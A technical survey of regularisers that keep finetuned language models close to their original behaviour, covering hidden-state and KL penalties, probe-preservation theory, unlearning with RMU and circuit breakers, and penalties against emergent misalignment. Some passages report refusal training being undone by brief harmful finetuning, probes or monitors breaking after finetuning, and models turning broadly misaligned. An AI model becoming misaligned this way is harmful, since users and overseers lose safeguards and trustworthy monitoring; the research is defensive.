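A hidden state can change a lot without losing useful information. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) give the example of adding the same constant to every hidden state, which moves each one away from its pretrained value but preserves the information. They study a more damaging change, which they call representational collapse. Finetuning can reduce pretrained hidden states, which are useful for many tasks, to only the information that one task needs.

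R3F is based on trust-region methods, which limit how far each training step can move a model. Ideally it would limit the movement of the hidden states, but this requires a distribution that the researchers could not compute, so R3F penalises changes in the outputs instead. At each step, it runs the current model with and without slight random noise added to the input vectors, and penalises the KL divergence between the two outputs in both directions. Because there is no reference model, R3F favours a model whose outputs are stable under noise, however far training has moved the model. A variant called R4F also limits how much the final classifier can magnify a change in the hidden state.

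The theory linking these outputs to hidden states is weak. Limiting the classifier ensures that a small change in the hidden state causes only a small change in the output. Protecting the hidden state requires the converse, that a small change in the output implies a small change in the hidden state. This fails whenever the classifier is insensitive to some direction, because the hidden state can then change by any amount along that direction without changing the output. The proof also uses the determinant of the classifier's matrix, which exists only if there are as many classes as hidden-state coordinates.

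The case for R3F is therefore mainly experimental. Aghajanyan and colleagues finetuned RoBERTa, a text model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, froze it, and trained linear layers on top for six other tasks. R3F or R4F gave the best result on all six. The methods also improved results on the tasks used for finetuning. With R4F, average accuracy on a language-understanding test in 15 languages rose from 80.9% to 81.4%.

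It is unclear how much of this comes from the noise, which has a scale of only 10⁻⁵. For small changes, the KL divergence shrinks with the square of the change, so the penalty should be tiny. The researchers also trained with dropout, which switches off random activations and may have made the two outputs differ more than the noise did.

Collapse can also undermine a constraint on outputs. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) studies PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can shift the output probabilities on the inputs it samples. Once the hidden states for different inputs have collapsed together, an update for one input also changes the outputs for others, and the limit stops working. The researchers claim this connection mainly for training that is close to collapse.

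Razdaibiedina and colleagues returned to comparing hidden states with a frozen model's but made the comparison more forgiving. Their method, REPINA, uses

penalty = λ × min over φ of Σ ‖h₀ − φ(h)‖²

The function φ estimates the old hidden state from the new one, and the penalty measures the error in that estimate. If finetuning rotates, rescales or shifts all the hidden states together, a suitable φ reverses the change and the penalty is zero. The penalty stays high if finetuning squashes the hidden states onto a single line, because no function can then fully recover the old ones.

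How strict the penalty is depends on which functions φ the developer allows. Allowing only φ(h) = h gives the basic penalty. A very large network could reconstruct the old states even from badly damaged ones. The researchers tested the basic penalty and a version in which φ is a two-layer network. They finetuned BERT-large on 13 language tasks, most of which had 10,000 training examples or fewer. The table shows their average results with and without SciTail, a science-question dataset on which ordinary finetuning did unusually badly.

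| Method | All 13 tasks | Without SciTail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 81.2 | 82.0 |
| R3F | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| Weight-distance penalty | 83.6 | 82.7 |
| Basic hidden-state penalty | 84.0 | 83.2 |
| REPINA with a small network | 84.4 | 83.5 |

REPINA beat ordinary finetuning by 3.2 points. Without SciTail, its advantage fell to 1.5 points and R3F's almost vanished. Giving φ more freedom added about 0.3 points, but some of that difference could come from the choice of layers, because the basic version used middle layers and the network version used the top layer.

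These scores are on the new tasks, so they mainly show that the penalty reduces overfitting. To measure preservation, Razdaibiedina and colleagues used separate probing experiments and a measure of how varied the hidden states remain, and REPINA did best on both. A probe trained on the original model's hidden states could still fail after REPINA training, because the penalty allows those states to rotate and shift.

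### Newer methods without a frozen target

Two later methods aim to keep hidden states stable without comparing them directly with a reference model's.

Learning-from-the-Undesirable, the method of Nam and colleagues, penalises the current model according to how much one bad update would change its hidden states. At each training step, the method attaches a small LoRA adapter and adjusts it once in the direction that increases the task loss. The penalty is the squared distance between the hidden states with and without this adjustment, averaged over layers and answer tokens. Training therefore favours weights whose hidden states are hard to disturb, but the penalty does not measure how far the model has moved from where it began.

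The researchers finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. Compared with ordinary finetuning, the penalty raised the average mathematics score from 51.5 to 54.2 and the knowledge score from 73.3 to 73.5. The gain in mathematics was larger after training on 3,000 general instructions. Ordinary finetuning lowered the mathematics score from 37.9 to 37.0, while the penalty raised it to 43.2.

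The clearest evidence that the penalty preserves behaviour comes from a safety test. Nam and colleagues trained the model to refuse harmful requests, either with or without the penalty, and then finetuned it on harmful answers for five steps. On one set of harmful requests, the model trained without the penalty complied 55% of the time, compared with 10% for the model trained with it. The method roughly tripled the time per training step. A faster version, which adds a vector to each layer's hidden states, took about 1.7 times as long as ordinary finetuning.

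They also replaced the hidden-state distance with a KL divergence between the outputs of the undisturbed and disturbed models. The hidden-state version scored 0.3 to 0.8 points higher on four groups of tests, and the researchers concluded that consistent hidden states matter more than consistent logits. The evidence for this is thin, because changing λ from 5 to 1 in the same experiments lowered the mathematics score to 48.1, below the score without any penalty. With a method this sensitive to its settings, it would take a larger margin or repeated runs to show which distance is better.

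Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning, introduced in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), puts its penalty on the weights. A singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a gain that measures how strongly the matrix carries one to the other. The method penalises changes in how the matrix maps the 768 highest-gain input directions to the 768 highest-gain output directions:

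penalty = λ × ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

Here W₀ is the original matrix, and the columns of V and U are those input and output directions. The remaining parts of the matrix can change freely. If the penalty covered every direction, it would become the ordinary squared weight distance. The method protects the strongest directions because the loss appears to be especially sensitive to changes there. It needs no anchor data or second model, and it took 6% more computing time than ordinary finetuning.

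The researchers trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on tests outside mathematics fell from 54.1 to 52.7 with ordinary finetuning and to 53.4 with the penalty. Its mathematics score rose from 36.5 to 37.8 with ordinary finetuning and to 39.2 with the penalty. Qwen2.5-3B lost 6.2 points outside mathematics with ordinary finetuning and still lost 4.6 with the penalty. For Llama-3.1-8B, there was little decline to prevent, because ordinary finetuning also improved its scores outside mathematics.

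The penalty also kept the average hidden state on each benchmark close to the original, although it does not measure hidden states. However, individual hidden states can change even when their average stays about the same.

### Retain terms in unlearning

Hidden-state penalties are used in unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge or behaviour from a model while trying to preserve the rest. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced a method called RMU. On hazardous text, such as papers relevant to biological weapons, its loss pushes the hidden states at one layer towards a fixed random vector, which makes them useless to the layers above. On ordinary text, a "retain" term penalises the squared distance from the frozen model's hidden states at the same layer. RMU trains only a few layers, up to and including that one, so all the layers above keep their original weights.

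Circuit breakers work in a similar way. Training turns the hidden states on harmful text away from their original direction, while a retain term keeps those on harmless text near the original. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports that removing refusals from the examples used for the retain term made the model more robust to attack but reduced its capabilities.

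In the same experiments, the researchers used a cosine loss on the harmful text because RMU's squared distance to a random vector failed to converge in their setting. This loss constrains the angle of the hidden states but not their length, which often grew dramatically once the circuit breakers took effect.

RMU is still a common baseline, though papers on newer methods report better results. In tests reported in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a projection-based method left two models with less of their hazardous knowledge than RMU did, and with slightly higher MMLU scores.

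### What a fixed hidden state guarantees

RMU's frozen upper layers matter because a hidden state affects the output only through the later layers. If the hidden states at some layer match the reference model's at every token, and all the weights above that layer are unchanged, the outputs must match too. If those weights change, the outputs can differ even when the hidden states match.

A model's behaviour can change even if its hidden states don't. Suppose finetuning leaves every hidden state exactly as it was, including the last one, but swaps the rows for "Sorry" and "Sure" in the final matrix, which turns hidden states into logits. The model would start to comply wherever it used to refuse, and the hidden-state penalty would be zero. Freezing the final matrix prevents this, and adding an output penalty would at least penalise the change on the anchor data.

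A penalty on the whole hidden state also discourages harmless changes. Shuffling the coordinates of the residual stream, with matching changes to every weight that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's outputs exactly the same but move nearly all its hidden states far from their old values. For a hidden state of length 100 whose coordinates average about zero, the squared distance would be around 20,000. A shift of 3 units along a direction that controls refusals would give a squared distance of only 9, even if it changed what the model did.

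Finetuning is unlikely to reorder the coordinates of a model's hidden states, but it may well move those states along directions that later layers hardly use. The basic penalty penalises that movement as heavily as an equally large movement that changes the model's refusals. REPINA ignores some harmless changes by allowing a correction, and subspace penalties can also ignore some of them.

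## What closeness in outputs implies for hidden states, and the reverse

An output penalty also constrains the hidden states, because the model computes its outputs from them. Unlike squared distance, it penalizes changes in the hidden states more in some directions than in others, and for small changes a single formula gives the size of the penalty.

### The output penalty as a weighted hidden-state penalty

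Suppose finetuning changes the logit of each token i at some position by Δzᵢ, and let p be the reference model's probabilities there. Putting the softmax into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(π₀‖π) = log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(Δzᵢ) − Σᵢ pᵢ Δzᵢ

When the changes are small, expanding the exponential and the logarithm to second order leaves

KL(π₀‖π) ≈ ½ [Σᵢ pᵢ Δzᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢ Δzᵢ)²]

The bracketed term is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. In matrix form it is ΔzᵀFΔz, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ and diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. KL(π‖π₀) has the same approximation.

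Now let δ be a small change in the hidden state at some layer, with all later layers fixed. The matrix J records how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of that hidden state, so Δz ≈ Jδ and

KL ≈ ½ δᵀJᵀFJδ

The squared distance is δᵀδ, so apart from a constant, the two penalties differ only in the matrix JᵀFJ. J removes hidden-state changes that do not affect the logits, and F gives less weight to logit changes for tokens the model is unlikely to choose at that position. An output penalty is therefore a hidden-state penalty that weights each direction by its effect on the current predictions, while squared distance weights all directions equally.

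With a vocabulary of three tokens, a logit shift of (0, +1, −1) has a squared length of 2 whatever the model's original probabilities are, but its effect on the output distribution depends on them. If they are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the KL divergence between the original and shifted distributions is about 0.011 nats. If the three tokens are equally likely, it is about 0.31 nats, nearly thirty times as much. A language model often assigns almost all the probability to one token, for instance in the middle of a long word, and at such positions an output penalty barely constrains the hidden state.

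Some changes to the last hidden state don't affect the output probabilities, so a penalty on those probabilities doesn't prevent them. Lengthening the state has no effect because the model rescales it before computing the logits, and a change that raises every logit equally has no effect because the softmax cancels it.

A squared-distance penalty pulls the hidden state straight back towards its original value. The output penalty instead pulls it by JᵀFJδ, which corrects the part of the change δ that affects the predictions and largely leaves the rest.

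The formula covers one position in one text. A hidden state also influences later tokens through attention, and the full output penalty adds up all these effects. The penalty averages over the anchor data, so it gives almost no weight to a direction that affects outputs only on other kinds of input. If the later layers are also being trained, they may come to undo a change made in earlier layers, and the hidden states in between can then change a lot without increasing the penalty.

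The approximation fails for large changes, and the error depends on whether a logit rises or falls. If a token has a probability of 0.001, raising its logit by 10 makes it 96% likely and gives a KL divergence of 3.1 nats, against a predicted 0.05. Lowering the logit by 10 gives only 0.009 nats. If the KL divergence is taken in the other direction, lowering the logit never gives more than about 0.001 nats, however far it falls. An output penalty therefore barely restricts hidden-state changes that only make unlikely tokens less likely.

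### Equal outputs and nearly equal outputs

How much this freedom matters depends on how closely the outputs determine the hidden states. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied this question for the last hidden state, h. Their theory covers language models and many image classifiers.

They start from an earlier result about two models that give identical probabilities on every input. Let w_y be the row of the final matrix for token y. The softmax implies that

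log p(y) − log p(y₀) = h · (w_y − w_y₀)

for any two tokens y and y₀. If the models' probabilities are equal, the left-hand sides are equal, and so are the right-hand sides. Each further token y supplies one more linear equation relating the two hidden states. With as many independent equations as the hidden state has coordinates, the solution is h = Ah′, where h′ is the second model's hidden state and the matrix A is the same for every input.

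The result requires more tokens than coordinates, and hidden states and rows that together span the space. Language models easily meet the first condition. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of coordinates in its hidden states.

A can be any invertible matrix, so it may rotate, stretch or mix the coordinates. A developer can still recover the same linear readings by training a new probe, because a probe with weights v on the first model gives the same readings as one with weights Aᵀv on the second. The old probe may give different readings on the second model, so finetuning could break an existing monitor even if the outputs match perfectly.

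When two models' outputs match closely but not exactly, their hidden states are no longer guaranteed to be linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to turning one model's hidden states into the other's.

The construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions. The rows of the final matrix are vectors of equal length ρ pointing in different directions, and each input's hidden state points close to the vector for its most likely token. The second model uses the same vectors but assigns them to different tokens, and each token's cluster of hidden states moves to that token's new vector. Every input keeps the same most likely token, but the neighbouring vectors now belong to different tokens, so the next most likely tokens change. For some reassignments, no linear map can turn the second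 model's hidden states back into the first's.

As the arrows grow longer, the softmax gives nearly all the probability to the nearest one. The others then have so little probability that swapping them hardly affects the KL divergence, while the hidden states do not move. The researchers simulated this and measured the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are related exactly by a linear map and 0 when they have no linear relation.

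| Arrow length ρ | KL divergence (nats) | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The same thing can happen on a small scale at a single position. Suppose two models both give "cat" a probability of 0.9998. The first gives "dog" 0.000199 and "car" 0.000001, and the second swaps those two probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.001 nats, even though the first model favours "dog" over "car" by 199 to 1 and the second favours "car" by the same ratio. A probe that separates animals from vehicles might depend on this information.

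The researchers also looked for the effect in trained networks. They repeatedly trained image classifiers with two-dimensional hidden states on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In one network, the hidden states for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in another, between those for cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their hidden states was only 0.55.

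This shows that training can shuffle which categories are neighbours, as in the proof. But the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1 nats, so it does not show that networks with nearly identical outputs can have different hidden states. Two dimensions also force the categories into a ring where each has only two neighbours, a constraint that a language model with thousands of dimensions does not have. In the same paper's synthetic experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations, with less variation between runs, so the worst case may be rarer in large models.

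### Logit distance

KL divergence fails to protect hidden states because it gives unlikely tokens so little weight. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, examine a measure that weights all tokens equally. They first shift each model's logits so that they average zero, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Writing u and u′ for the shifted logits of the two models, they define

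d² = average over inputs of ‖u − u′‖²

and call d the logit distance. In the example of the cat, the dog and the car, d² is 56 at that position, although the KL divergence is only 0.001 nats.

Two inequalities connect the measures:

d² ≥ 2 KL

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

The first inequality always holds, so a small logit distance implies a small KL divergence. The proof uses the fact that the matrix F from the second-order formula never increases a vector's length. The second inequality holds only if both models give every token a probability of at least τ, with τ below 1/3.

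The second inequality would let an output penalty protect hidden states, but its factor is too large to give useful protection in practice. If the smallest probability is 10⁻⁵, then log τ is about −11.5 and the factor is 4 × 132.5 / 10⁻⁵, or about 5 × 10⁷. A KL divergence of 0.001 nats then guarantees only that d² is below about 50,000. To guarantee that d² is below 1, the KL divergence would have to be under 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens the factor is even larger, because at least one token must have a probability of 7 × 10⁻⁶ or less.

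The researchers show that no proof can remove the 1/τ from the factor, though a better one might shrink the logarithmic part. For example, if a token's probability halves from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵, its log-probability changes by 0.69, but the KL divergence is only about 4 × 10⁻⁶ nats. A symmetric version of the KL divergence has the same weakness.

A small logit distance does imply similar hidden states. The guarantee for the last layer is

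mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

Here m is the number of coordinates in the hidden state. The first model's logits vary in m independent directions, and μ is their variance along the direction in which they vary least. The guarantee weakens as μ shrinks. A language model with thousands of coordinates may well have directions along which its logits barely vary, in which case even a modest logit distance would guarantee little.

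Nielsen and colleagues also prove that if a linear probe can read a concept from one model, some linear probe can read it from the other, with an error at most proportional to d². As with exact equality, this result concerns the best probe for the second model, which may differ from the one used on the first.

### Probes on distilled models

The 2026 paper tests these ideas with distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Its most telling experiment used SUB, a dataset of 38,400 synthetic bird images. Each image shows one of 33 species and is labelled with one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour. The researchers trained teachers to predict both species and attribute from a last hidden state of only ten numbers.

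The students saw only the teacher's outputs for species. One group minimised the KL divergence from the teacher, and two others matched its logits, using either squared or absolute differences. The researchers then trained linear probes to read the attributes from the hidden states. They repeated the experiment with five teachers and five students for each.

| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy of probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
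|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student matching logits, absolute | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student matching logits, squared | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The students trained on KL named the species slightly more accurately than their teachers did, but almost no information about the attributes remained readable. Logit matching preserved most of that information. Guessing would give an attribute accuracy of 0.03.

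One reason may be that naming the species requires few dimensions. When the researchers gave the students smaller hidden states, the KL-trained ones matched the teacher's species accuracy with three numbers, while the others needed at least six. The teacher's logits, one for each of 33 species, can contain everything in its ten-number hidden state, including details that affect only the unlikely species. A student that matches all the logits has to reproduce those details, but one trained on KL can leave them out with little increase in its loss.

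In the SUB result, the students trained on KL also had a larger KL divergence from their teachers on the test images (0.65 nats, compared with 0.15 and 0.17). Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from poorer training on the main objective, which weakens the result as evidence about closeness.

A second experiment, on the 100 image categories of CIFAR-100, largely avoids this problem because the KL divergences were nearly equal, at 1.29 nats for the students trained on KL and 1.32 and 1.33 for those trained with logit matching. The mean canonical correlation was still only 0.52 with KL training, compared with 0.76 and 0.77 with logit matching. However, the students' outputs were far from identical to the teacher's, and the experiment did not include attribute probes.

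Matching logits is not necessarily the better penalty, because it gives a token that the model will never produce as much weight as one that it produces constantly. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that if the logits of unlikely tokens are mostly noise, the student learns the noise. In a language model, nearly every token in the vocabulary is unlikely at any given position, and they have not yet tested the method on one.

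### From hidden states to outputs

Guarantees in the reverse direction are stronger, as long as the later weights stay fixed. Suppose the developer freezes the final matrix and finetuning moves its input, the last hidden state, by δ. Let D be the length of the longest difference between any two of its rows. The gap between two logits can then change by at most D‖δ‖. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, gives

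KL(π₀‖π) ≤ D²‖δ‖² / 8

If D is 2, moving the hidden state a distance of 1 produces a KL divergence of at most 0.5 nats, regardless of the vocabulary size or how unlikely some tokens are.

A change that is small relative to the length of the hidden state can still reverse the model's answer. Suppose the reference model refuses a request, with a probability of 0.999 for "Sorry" and 0.001 for "Sure". The gap between their logits is 6.9. If the unembedding rows for the two tokens differ by a vector of length 2, moving the hidden state 3.45 units along that vector towards "Sure" closes the gap, and moving it any further makes the model more likely to comply than to refuse. For a hidden state of length 100, the squared length of this move is about 12, or 0.1% of the hidden state's squared length.

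In a space of 3,584 dimensions, a move of the same length in a random direction would typically change the gap by only about 0.12 and leave the probability of "Sure" close to 0.001. The squared distance is 12 in both cases, but the KL divergence is about 0.69 nats for the first move and less than 0.00001 for the random one. A hidden-state penalty weak enough to permit the harmless move also permits the dangerous one. Which move happens depends on the task loss, and training on harmful answers would push directly towards "Sure".

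When two answers are nearly tied, both penalties stay small even if the more likely answer changes. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.55 and "Sure" has 0.45, a move of just over 0.1 units along the same vector makes "Sure" the more likely token. Reversing the two probabilities takes 0.2 units and adds only 0.02 nats to the output penalty. If the software always picks the most likely token, the whole reply changes.

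Later layers can amplify a change in an earlier layer's hidden states before it reaches the logits. The bound then depends on the largest possible amplification, which is hard to calculate and may be very large. This is a reason to be careful with penalties on early layers, where a small change may have a large effect on the outputs.

The bound disappears if finetuning also changes the final matrix. Nielsen and colleagues describe two models with five labels and two-dimensional hidden states. The second model's hidden states are the first's rotated by 45 degrees, and the rows of its final matrix are rotated by 45 degrees in the opposite direction. The mean canonical correlation between the models is 1 for both the hidden states and the rows, so a new linear probe could recover the same information from either model. But the second model assigns label 2 to inputs that the first assigns label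 1.

To rule out such cases, the researchers define another measure of dissimilarity, which compares the hidden states using both models' final matrices. When it is zero, the outputs are equal. When it is small, the logit distance is at most this dissimilarity times a factor that grows with the largest singular value of the matrices formed from differences between rows. That singular value measures how strongly the rows can magnify a change, so the bound again depends on the most sensitive direction.

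### Starting from shared weights

These theorems compare the last layers of any two models of the same type, regardless of how each was produced. They do not cover the middle layers, where many probes are applied. Nielsen and colleagues explain that a comparable theory for intermediate representations would first require knowing what a model's outputs determine about those representations, which is an open problem. Two models with identical outputs may still have middle layers that differ in ways no linear map can describe.

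Finetuning is also a special case because the finetuned model starts as an exact copy of the reference model, with the same arrangement of hidden states. The students in the distillation experiments were new networks, so nothing in particular led them to arrange their hidden states as the teacher did. For a finetuned model to reach the shuffled arrangement in the proof, the task loss would have to push whole clusters of hidden states past one another. The matrix A that relates old and new hidden states may therefore stay close to the identity, in which case an old probe would keep working.

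The shared start probably limits how far the hidden states move, since they move only where training pushes them. The partly restored concept distances that Elcock and colleagues measured under a KL penalty are consistent with this. But the second-order formula still has directions in which the output penalty barely resists changes to a hidden state, if the task loss pushes it that way.

Research on unlearning gives more direct evidence that old structure survives. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model, the oracle, on the English alone, so it never learned Korean. Then they finetuned the first model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, using KL divergence as the loss, until the loss was close to zero.

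The finetuned model had forgotten Korean, judging by its outputs. But when the researchers trained it on Korean text again, it relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A student that started from random weights and matched the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The result held at every learning rate they tried, and in a second experiment where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

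The three models gave nearly the same outputs on both kinds of text, so their different relearning speeds must come from something not visible in the outputs. The obvious explanation is the starting weights. But relearning speed is only an indirect sign of what the hidden states contain, and the experiment does not show whether an old probe would still have worked.

Hidden-state methods can also leave traces of a removed ability in the model. Lee and colleagues also removed Korean with RMU, a hidden-state method, and the model again relearned it quickly. Relearning was much slower in a randomly initialised network distilled from the treated model's outputs.

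They then tried intermediate starting points by shrinking the treated model's weights and adding random noise before distillation. Heavier damage to the weights made the removal more robust but required more computation to repair the model. The original weights retain a lot, which is a problem for unlearning but useful to a developer who wants to preserve prior behaviour. This persistence may protect a finetuned model's hidden states better than the theorems alone would suggest.

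## A direct comparison with both penalties measured on the training data

Which penalty protects a model better in an ordinary finetuning run depends on where the task loss pushes the hidden states, so the question can't be answered by theory alone. Kaczér and colleagues compared the two penalties directly in an ICML 2026 paper. They focused on companies that let customers finetune a model through an API. These companies often can't tell from the training data which runs will cause emergent misalignment, so they need a defence they can apply to every run, including harmless ones.

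### Harmful training sets and an automated judge

The researchers trained LoRA adapters of rank 32 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, using four sets of harmful examples. One was the insecure code from Betley's team. The other three contained harmful answers to legal, medical and security questions. Chua and colleagues had generated these sets with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and filtered them so that the harm was subtle. Each set had 6,000 examples, of which the researchers used 5,400 for a single pass of training and held back the rest for testing.

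Each finetuned model then answered 24 open-ended questions on general subjects. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

The researchers applied the same test to 30 held-out questions from each training set's field. On these questions, a high rate of misaligned answers counts as success, because the harmful task stands in for whatever a customer wants the model to learn. An ideal penalty would leave this in-domain rate unchanged and bring the general rate close to zero.

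Both penalties used the training examples as their anchor data. LDIFS penalised the squared distance between the two models' residual streams at every token and every fifth layer. The researchers tried five strengths of each penalty, from 0.01 to 1.0, and chose λ = 0.1 for KL and λ = 1.0 for LDIFS. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers with each penalty and without one.

| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL | General, LDIFS | In-domain, no penalty | In-domain, KL | In-domain, LDIFS |
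|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 53.0 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 26.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 22.0 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 51.3 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 17.7 |

The KL penalty reduced general misalignment by about 90% on every training set, while LDIFS left it almost unchanged. For legal data the paper reports two KL results, 2.21% in one table and 2.96% in another, both reductions of roughly 90%. The in-domain rates beside them also differ (8.7% and 9.2%), so the two results probably come from separate runs.

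On the general questions after legal training, the share of incoherent answers fell from 22.7% to 2.3% with the KL penalty. The penalty therefore did not lower the misalignment rate by making answers incoherent, which would have kept them from counting as misaligned.

The KL penalty also reduced what the model learned from the training data. The in-domain rate fell by half or more on three of the datasets and by about a third on the medical one. The loss on code may be larger than it appears, because the judge evidently marks some ordinary code as misaligned. It marked 14.6% of in-domain answers that way for a model trained on secure code. Measured from that baseline, the KL penalty cut the effect of training from 37 percentage points to 11.

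The KL penalty had similar results on the 32-billion-parameter version of the model. It reduced general misalignment from 40.8% to 5.8% after legal training and from 40.8% to 2.9% after security training, and the in-domain rates fell by about three-quarters. The table for this larger model has no row for LDIFS, so the comparison of the two penalties comes only from the smaller model.

The general rates also depend on how the researchers asked the questions. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that, for the same two sizes of Qwen2.5, lengthening the prompts in the standard test substantially changes the measured misalignment. The 2% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate a company would see in use. This problem affects the comparison between KL and LDIFS less, because both models answered the same questions.

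The study's best method overall was mixing a small amount of safe conversation into the training data, which reduced general misalignment nearly as much as the KL penalty did and left in-domain learning intact.

### How the results change with penalty strength

A single setting hides much of the difference between the two penalties. The sweep on medical data shows it best.

| λ | General, KL | In-domain, KL | General, LDIFS | In-domain, LDIFS |
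|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 19.8 | 51.7 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 21.2 | 52.4 |
| 0.03 | 10.3 | 52.5 | 21.3 | 52.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 35.8 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 51.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 20.2 | 51.3 |

At λ = 0.03, the KL penalty halved general misalignment without measurably reducing in-domain learning. At λ = 0.3, it prevented both general misalignment and in-domain learning. On code, λ = 0.03 was more effective, cutting general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% while the in-domain rate stayed at 50%. No setting worked as well after legal or security training. There, λ = 0.03 left general misalignment at about 19% and 14%, respectively, and a penalty strong enough to lower it to 2% or 3% also removed more than half of the in-domain learning.

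A company that sets one λ for all its customers will therefore restrict training too much on some data or too little on other data, and it won't know in advance which. Kaczér and colleagues picked λ = 0.1 after seeing results on these same training sets, so their headline figures for KL are somewhat optimistic.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn the narrow harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned if the training loss includes a KL term. They also found that the broadly misaligned solution achieves a lower task loss. Ordinary training therefore favours the broad solution, and the KL penalty has to outweigh that advantage. Kaczér and colleagues cite an earlier report by Turner and colleagues that the broad misalignment returns after a little further training without the penalty.

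### A task that the KL penalty blocked

In-domain misalignment is an awkward measure of learning because few people would want a model to learn it. The researchers therefore added two harmless tasks. One, called OpSwap, consists of short arithmetic problems in which the symbols may have new meanings. For example, in tier 0 the symbols have their usual meanings, and (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 10. In tier 1, plus and times trade places, so 4 + 2 equals 8, as does the whole expression. Tier 2 swaps minus and divide as well. In tier 3, plus means subtract, minus means multiply, times means divide and divide means add.

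The score is the percentage of answers that match the correct one exactly.

| Model | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 40.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary finetuning | 37.0 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 37.7 |
| KL, λ = 0.1 | 48.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| LDIFS, λ = 0.1 | 36.0 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 37.7 |

With ordinary symbols, the model trained with KL did better than both the original model and ordinary finetuning. With redefined symbols, it scored exactly the same as the original model. Difficulty doesn't explain this, since ordinary finetuning did slightly better on tier 3 than on tier 1. LDIFS did not have the same effect as KL, though the researchers ran it here at λ = 0.1, a tenth of the strength in their main comparison.

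Some of this follows from the form of the loss. Suppose the correct next token has probability q = 10⁻⁶ under the reference model and probability p under the finetuned one. The least costly way to raise p is to take probability from all the other tokens in proportion, so the loss at that position is

−log p + λ [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

This takes the penalty to be KL(π‖π₀), as the order of the terms in the paper's formula suggests. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

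1/p = λ [log(p/(1 − p)) + 13.8]

where 13.8 is log((1 − q)/q). The solution is p ≈ 0.69 for λ = 0.1 and p ≈ 0.09 for λ = 1. Longer training cannot raise p above that level, because the task loss and the penalty are then in balance. The penalty is much gentler on tokens that the reference model finds merely unlikely. If q is 0.01 instead of one in a million, the balance at λ = 0.1 lies above 0.99.

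In OpSwap, the reference model often gives the correct token almost no probability. After "4 + 2 =", a competent model puts nearly all its probability on 6, but the correct answer in tier 1 is 8. Finetuning repeatedly trains the model to predict such improbable tokens, and the penalty raises the loss whenever it does.

The calculation explains a lower score, but not a score of zero. At λ = 0.1 the correct token should still be the most likely one. Even if the software samples at random and an answer depends on three such tokens, all three would be correct about a third of the time (0.69³ ≈ 0.33). Ordinary finetuning scored 30% to 38%, so a model at the optimum should score near 10%. The penalty should not stop learning at the start either, because its gradient on a token is close to zero while the finetuned model still gives that token almost no probability.

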